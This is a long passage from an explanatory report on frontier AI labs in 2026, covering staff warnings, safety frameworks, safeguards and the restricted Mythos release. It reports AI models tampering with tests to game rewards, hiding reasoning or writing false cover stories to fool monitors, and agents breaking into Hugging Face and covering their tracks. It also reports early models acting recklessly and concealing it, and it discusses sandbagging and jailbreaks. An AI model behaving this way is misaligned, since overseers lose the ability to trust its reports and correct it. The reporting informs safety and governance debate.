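One of the signers at Anthropic was Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced his resignation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his posts, in which he predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and said they would acquire real power and resources. Like the other signers, he worried about AI that improves itself, but he no longer thought it right to keep working on it.

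Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The higher share of signers at Anthropic fits his description but only weakly supports it, since people had many reasons to sign or not.

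Coxon gave up a lot of money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and Cameron cites an estimate that nearly every employee there became a millionaire on paper when the company went public in November. But Coxon had worked there for only four months, and he kept his equity in OpenAI.

Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed his decision to speak out but called on him and other researchers to be more specific.

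Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Three Anthropic colleagues soon supported much of his account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, added that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

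All three work on safety, so they may not be typical of the company. Hubinger's estimate is high compared with the 5% median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though that figure covered a broader outcome and, in most versions of the question, a longer period.

### Models that may be too dangerous to release

By November, some of the worry had shifted from future systems to models the companies had already built. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether, which goes much further than the July statement.

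Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as a few people with a grudge. But the two companies together employ close to 10,000 people at least, and worried staff have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources may not work at either company. "Many employees" is the sources' own impression of their colleagues, and outsiders can't tell how many people they meant.

Staff at several frontier companies also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. This seems to contradict Marks, who said that senior people worry more. Both could be right if Marks meant senior researchers and the staff meant managers. Or executives may be frightened of the risks but carry on because they fear their competitors, and their staff could easily mistake this for indifference.

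Mills gives two technical reasons for the alarm. One is that reinforcement learning can reward cheating. In this method, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For example, a model that gets points when its program passes a set of tests might learn to tamper with the tests, because that is easier than writing a good program. More capable models find more of these shortcuts, including ways around safety restrictions. The Hugging Face break-in resembles this on a larger scale, though it happened during an evaluation, not in training.

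The other reason is that monitors are losing a way to catch such behaviour. Developers have had models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, so that a person or another program can check it for rule-breaking. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what actually leads to the action. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning, and sometimes hide it entirely or write a false "cover story" that satisfies the monitor. The two problems are worse together, because overseers most need honest reasoning from a model that has learned to cheat.

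An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and cited a recent delay in pretraining. Neither spokesperson disputed that staff are worried.

Some people who spoke to Mills favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through particular products, such as tools for science or business. But Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

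### Risks inside the laboratory

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, had made a similar point eight weeks earlier. They don't work for a lab, but they had just published a paper on automated AI research with co-authors including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a briefing at which Chan said that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that companies have not put internal safeguards in place. Outsiders may therefore learn little about how staff have been using a model from the safety tests that companies publish before its release.

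The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its monitors raised no alarm about the agents' behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the safety monitoring it applies to public versions.

Testers have a legitimate reason to switch safeguards off, which is to learn what a model can do without them. Those incidents are strong evidence that the companies did not contain their tests properly, but weaker evidence about the models that staff use every day for coding and research. Chan did not tie his warning to a specific case.

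If the July signers' main fear came true, it would nevertheless happen during everyday internal use, because a model that automates AI research works inside the company. Keeping that model from customers would prevent them from misusing it, but would not stop it from misbehaving while it helped to build its successor.

Such misbehaviour could also be hard to detect afterwards. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to "cover their tracks" and alter their reasoning transcripts, which supports what Mills's sources later said about unreliable reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". In a comment on the July statement, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to start by disclosing more about how they train frontier models and use them internally, since the public and policymakers can't make democratic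 decisions about risks they know too little about.

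## Which capabilities do AI companies officially treat as dangerous?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. All five frameworks cover help with chemical or biological weapons, but they differ on cyberattack, manipulation and the automation of AI research. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards. None of the frameworks has a threshold for job loss or ordinary fraud.

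The frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July, the fifth this year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. xAI's framework (2026) took effect on 30 June and replaced the one published in December (xAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the oldest, from April 2025. Entries marked 2025 for Meta and xAI come from versions the companies have since replaced.

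| Framework | Capabilities covered | Example of a threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon | Filters on answers, vetted access, tighter security and published risk analysis |
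| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | "Critical" for cyberattack: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | At "High", no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The model can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm | Measures to reduce the risk, planned in advance |
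| Meta, April 2026 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | How much the model helps someone carry out a threat scenario (2025) | An end to development if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk (2025) |
| xAI, June 2026 | Malicious use; loss of control (2025) | A dishonesty rate of one in two on a test of honesty (2025) | No release unless the model scores below the limit (2025) |

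Most of these thresholds describe what somebody could do with a model, so assessing them takes judgment. A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it may measure the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the honesty test xAI chose in August 2025 had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results. A model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still pass. In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

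Two comparisons of published frameworks include none from a mainland Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, names twelve developers, including South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The institute's list is a year old, so it would not include newer frameworks. If Z.ai still has no published framework, that matters because its best open-weight model is only about half a year behind the leading closed models at hacking.

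### Biological weapons, from test to safeguard

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists such a project would otherwise need.

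Before a release, Anthropic gives the model automated tasks and runs trials with people, but no single score determines whether the model has reached a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model is far enough below a threshold. Because the company bears the burden of proof, a model that may be dangerous can get the safeguards before anyone has shown that it could help build a weapon.

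For CB-1, the safeguards come in layers. Anthropic (2026) keeps online its original plan, from 2024, which had four:

- access controls, which give vetted users different limits from everyone else
- classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan questions and answers as they appear and can block them
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model looks for suspicious conversations and passes them to a stronger one
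- a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round the other safeguards

The current policy adds payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model itself.

Most customers notice only the classifiers. Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names: Claude Fable, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted and is open only to vetted organisations. When Fable 5 came out in June, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any question the classifiers flagged as risky. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the flagged questions were harmless.

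Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut blocks on biology questions by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of the blocked questions may have been innocent, so protection against weapon-makers may have fallen by much less than 85%.

Anthropic treats its recent top models as having reached CB-1 but is less sure about CB-2. In the system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2.

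*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, before either model came out. It recommended new tests, larger trials with people and independent assessments. The criticism is fair because old tests are least useful when a model is close to the threshold.

If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as today's to more uses of the model, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to beat, but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

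OpenAI has a similar pair of thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI added safeguards and expert testing in June 2025 as its models approached that level.

### Cyberattack

A company's list of thresholds is an incomplete guide to what it treats as dangerous. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, even though the company described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had tested on cyber tasks. Anthropic still restricts hacking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and that organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

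In April 2025, OpenAI published two thresholds for cyber capabilities, High and the more severe Critical. At the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called High vague, warned that models might greatly help human hackers before the models could automate attacks, and said Critical sounded "extremely high". Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach Critical.

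The Critical level requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

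The threshold only partly explains these measures, because OpenAI was also reacting to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The company said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it promised to revise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Manipulation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind took opposite approaches to manipulation in 2025. In April, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI would instead address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

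OpenAI's decision fits the criteria it introduced at the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fails the last criterion, since opinions usually shift gradually and can shift back. But an election is hard to undo, and the experiments on political persuasion show that researchers can measure at least part of the effect.

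In May 2026 OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its policies with a second framework, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it and the earlier framework together describe OpenAI's practices and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation to comply with these laws but doesn't count it among the dangers it tracks voluntarily. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation either.

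### Loss of control

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets. Such a system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. The company thinks this applies first to models inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

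No test can settle whether a model would do this, so Anthropic relies on an argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims among other things that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low", but raised its rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1.

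Meta now names loss of control as one of its three risk areas, after an update it described as significantly more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI lists several related abilities as research topics but has not yet set thresholds for them. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself without help, undermine safeguards and sandbag (deliberately do badly in a test).

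### Automated AI research

The companies set different thresholds for automated research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level when it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Critical means fully automated research, for example when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Google DeepMind merged its research and misalignment categories in April, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This makes some sense, since a model that runs research also has the best opportunity to sabotage it.

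Anthropic has a single threshold, which a model can cross in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

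In July Anthropic ruled out a broader reading of the threshold. If progress would have slowed by half without AI but held steady with it, AI would have doubled the speed of research, but the threshold would not have been crossed. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress may continue at the same pace. But a company could then come to depend on AI for most of its research without ever crossing the threshold.

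An earlier version of the policy had a lower threshold, for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Some of what that threshold required still applies, because the company's Risk Reports must discuss misalignment anyway. But Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

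The definition matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply only to models that meet it. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The current policy requires Anthropic to delay such a model only if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic reasons that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. It can still choose to pause in other cases.

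Anthropic reports that none of its models has crossed the research threshold. It judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers, and METR's tests were consistent with that. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the newest system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) strongly disputes the company's treatment of the subject under a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### Faster tasks and faster progress

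The best public measurements of research automation seem to contradict each other. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks people gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. In September, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday.

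By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, sounded less cautious in an interview that The News International covered in November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

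Both reports can be right, because OpenAI counted completed tasks and Google DeepMind looked at the pace of progress. If agents instantly did half of a team's work, people would still need as long as before to do the other half, so the team would at most double its speed. Progress also depends on computing power, which agents don't supply. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

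The difference affects which thresholds a company would cross. Google DeepMind's steady trend would not count as an acceleration under Anthropic's definition, no matter how much code AI wrote. OpenAI's High level depends on how much help each researcher gets, so a model could reach it before progress sped up. OpenAI still seems worried. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

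### Why job loss and fraud are missing

The companies say the frameworks were never meant to cover every risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as extra scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, with other policies dealing with the rest. For those other risks, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

This argument is mostly convincing for fraud. A threshold is useful when a stronger model makes a harm much more likely and safeguards can prevent it. Scammers already do well with weak models, so holding back a stronger one would achieve little. Closing the accounts of people who break the rules is a more natural response. The argument will weaken if agents start to run whole frauds.

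Job loss is harder to exclude as too small a harm, since OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe, and mass unemployment could easily cost that much. Difficulty of measurement is not a good reason to exclude it either, because Anthropic's research threshold already depends on whether models could replace its entire research staff. Anthropic's policy treats that capability as a danger to international security and doesn't mention the researchers' jobs.

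No level of job loss obliges any of the five companies to do anything under its framework, although a model that crosses the biological threshold gets stronger safeguards. A company could give good reasons for not handling job loss with the same tools as biological weapons: unemployment usually builds up slowly, governments are better placed to respond with taxes and benefits, and a filter against replacing human work would block much of what customers pay for. But these reasons don't explain why the companies commit to so little.

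## When have companies held back a model because of what it could do?

The two best-known cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI was worried about possible harms it had not seen, while Anthropic had already seen its model write working attacks on major software. Anthropic has since released a similar model with its hacking skills blocked, and in November 2026 it delayed training a new one.

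### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could continue almost any opening text in passable prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing messages, or to impersonate others online. In February 2019 it released a version about a twelfth the size and withheld the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August. In November OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists had built and published a model of the same size.

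In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what effect text on demand would have. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage whenever it came out, so the lack of trouble in the months that followed doesn't show that the delay helped.

Companies also held back some narrower systems in the years after GPT-2. Google announced its image generator Imagen in 2022 without releasing it, and in 2024 OpenAI limited its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, to a small group of testers. But according to thezvi, Mythos Preview was the first model since GPT-2 that its maker did not initially offer to the public.

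### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, says that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the widely used video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

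To attack software, someone must find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a piece of code or input that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at this second step was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. The biggest concern was that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

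A test on the Firefox browser gives the clearest comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147 but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the task into a formal test, which its *System Card* (2026) describes. The model had five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 attempts in all. To succeed fully, it had to make the browser's JavaScript engine read a secret file and copy it elsewhere.

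Mythos Preview did this very reliably. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and ran the test again. The new model still did far better. It could exploit four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which normally confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the browser, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. The result therefore shows that the model is skilled at a difficult step of an attack, but not that it could take over an up-to-date browser.

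CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, each from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also considers the test nearly saturated, meaning that the best models are close to the highest achievable score.

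In tests by outside evaluators, an early version of Mythos Preview became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial network and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's testers at AISI, also reports an improvement over earlier models. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that in the same tests the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

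Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide margin of error (3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These results support Anthropic's central claim about its model, at least for exploits, though some people had suspected the company of exaggerating to advertise it.

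### The decision of 7 April

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. Its safety framework did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card, and the company judged that catastrophic risks remained low in every area the framework covers. The framework has no threshold for cyberattack, so Anthropic had made no formal commitment about the ability that worried it most.

Anthropic restricted access to the model through a defence programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Participants could use the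 model only for cybersecurity, to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that large companies depend on, and can rarely afford to search it extensively for flaws. The partners include some of the richest companies in the world, and a few of them compete with Anthropic. Restricting a release gives the chosen users an advantage over everyone else.

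Partners also worked under lighter controls than Anthropic planned for the public. Anthropic's automated monitors sorted suspicious use into three groups: prohibited work such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as writing exploits, and ordinary searches for flaws. The monitors recorded partners' use without blocking it, because a defender may need to write an exploit to prove a flaw is real. For a public model with similar skills, Anthropic intended to block all prohibited work and most high-risk work.

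Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer other models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous answers, and it wanted to try those safeguards first on a less risky model. It set no date and no test for the safeguards to pass, so outsiders could not check whether it had met its own condition. Willison, a software developer who was not among the chosen partners, found the risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

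Anthropic's own staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Early in training, the company was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, which it had not done with any earlier model. On rare occasions, early versions took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases they seemed to hide what they had done.

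Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to then, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but will take clients up more dangerous climbs. Staff similarly gave the new model more freedom and checked on it less often.

The model also helped with Anthropic's own research. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Still, the restriction kept a dangerous tool away from criminals without slowing work on later models.

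### Fable and Mythos

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release.

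One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release with safeguards that it now called robust enough. Anthropic had earlier called for safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable's were not precise, and the company admitted that they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes stop harmless requests. Its two statements are hard to reconcile, but it seems to have released the model early by accepting more false alarms.

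Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers look for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. At launch they passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift only the safeguards on biology and chemistry.

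This arrangement gives the public most of the benefits of a stronger model, but it relies on classifiers to prevent misuse. To misuse Mythos Preview, a criminal first had to get into a small group of vetted organisations, whereas anyone can open an account to use Fable. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, though those tests did not include attempts to get round the classifiers.

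Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, since a skilled attacker may split a job into many innocent-looking requests.

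The group of trusted users has kept growing. In October Anthropic opened a programme that security professionals can apply to join. It has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the level called Specialized Access. Government orders have also affected who could use these models, and at one point Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored them.

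OpenAI has its own defence programme, Daybreak, which Epoch AI counts alongside Glasswing as part of this year's extra investment in finding flaws. The companies differed most clearly in the spring, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to its partners. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch, and suggested that Anthropic may have been too cautious.

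The comparison is weaker than it looks. Some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were too easy for both models to show a difference. On newer and harder tests, the version that went to partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. The launch of GPT-5.5 is good evidence that a model somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview could be released without immediate disaster, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos Preview itself had gone to the public.

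### Did the feared harm come?

Nobody has reported the widespread destruction that Mythos Preview might have caused if it had been freely available, but the number of known software flaws has risen steeply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

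The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady, while the total number of recorded flaws grew sharply. If 1.4% applies to the full count in both years, attackers exploited fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026, roughly twice as many. AI may have helped the attackers, or they may have had more published flaws to choose from. The 2026 figure could still rise, because attackers often take months to use a flaw.

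These numbers also don't measure damage. A flaw counts once whether criminals use it against one small firm or a thousand hospitals. A rise in recorded flaws can even be good news, because people have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

Glasswing probably contributed to the surge in recorded flaws. Epoch AI found that recorded high-severity and critical flaws for 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the arrival of both Mythos Preview and $100 million to spend on searching for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

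There is some evidence that other AI models could have found the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw in a piece of code the model has been given is easier than finding it in a whole program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

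Other users were more impressed. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious. These improvements still save a lot of work, because people have to check what the model reports.

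Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. By early June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix.

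The true share may be higher, since maintainers can repair a flaw without anyone updating the list, and some reports were probably recent. Companies that used the model on their own private code may also have fixed many flaws that never appeared on the list. But the low count is still a serious weakness in a programme meant to give defenders a head start, because an attacker who independently finds a reported flaw can exploit it until someone repairs it.

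Nobody could tell from even a perfect count of repairs how much harm the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Criminals might never have found any of the 217 repaired flaws, or one of those repairs might have stopped an attack on a national power grid. Anthropic also can't take credit for every attack that did not happen, since criminals who do well enough with old flaws might have ignored the new model.

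The restriction gained some time, but not much. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about six or seven months on cyber tests, which would put an open model with similar skills around the end of 2026. People who download such a model can remove its safeguards. The benefit of Glasswing therefore depends heavily on how many important flaws its members fix before then, and on whether hospitals, water companies and everyone else install the fixes.

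### The steps of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced measures that apply at an earlier stage, during training and research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices AI developers make, and that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

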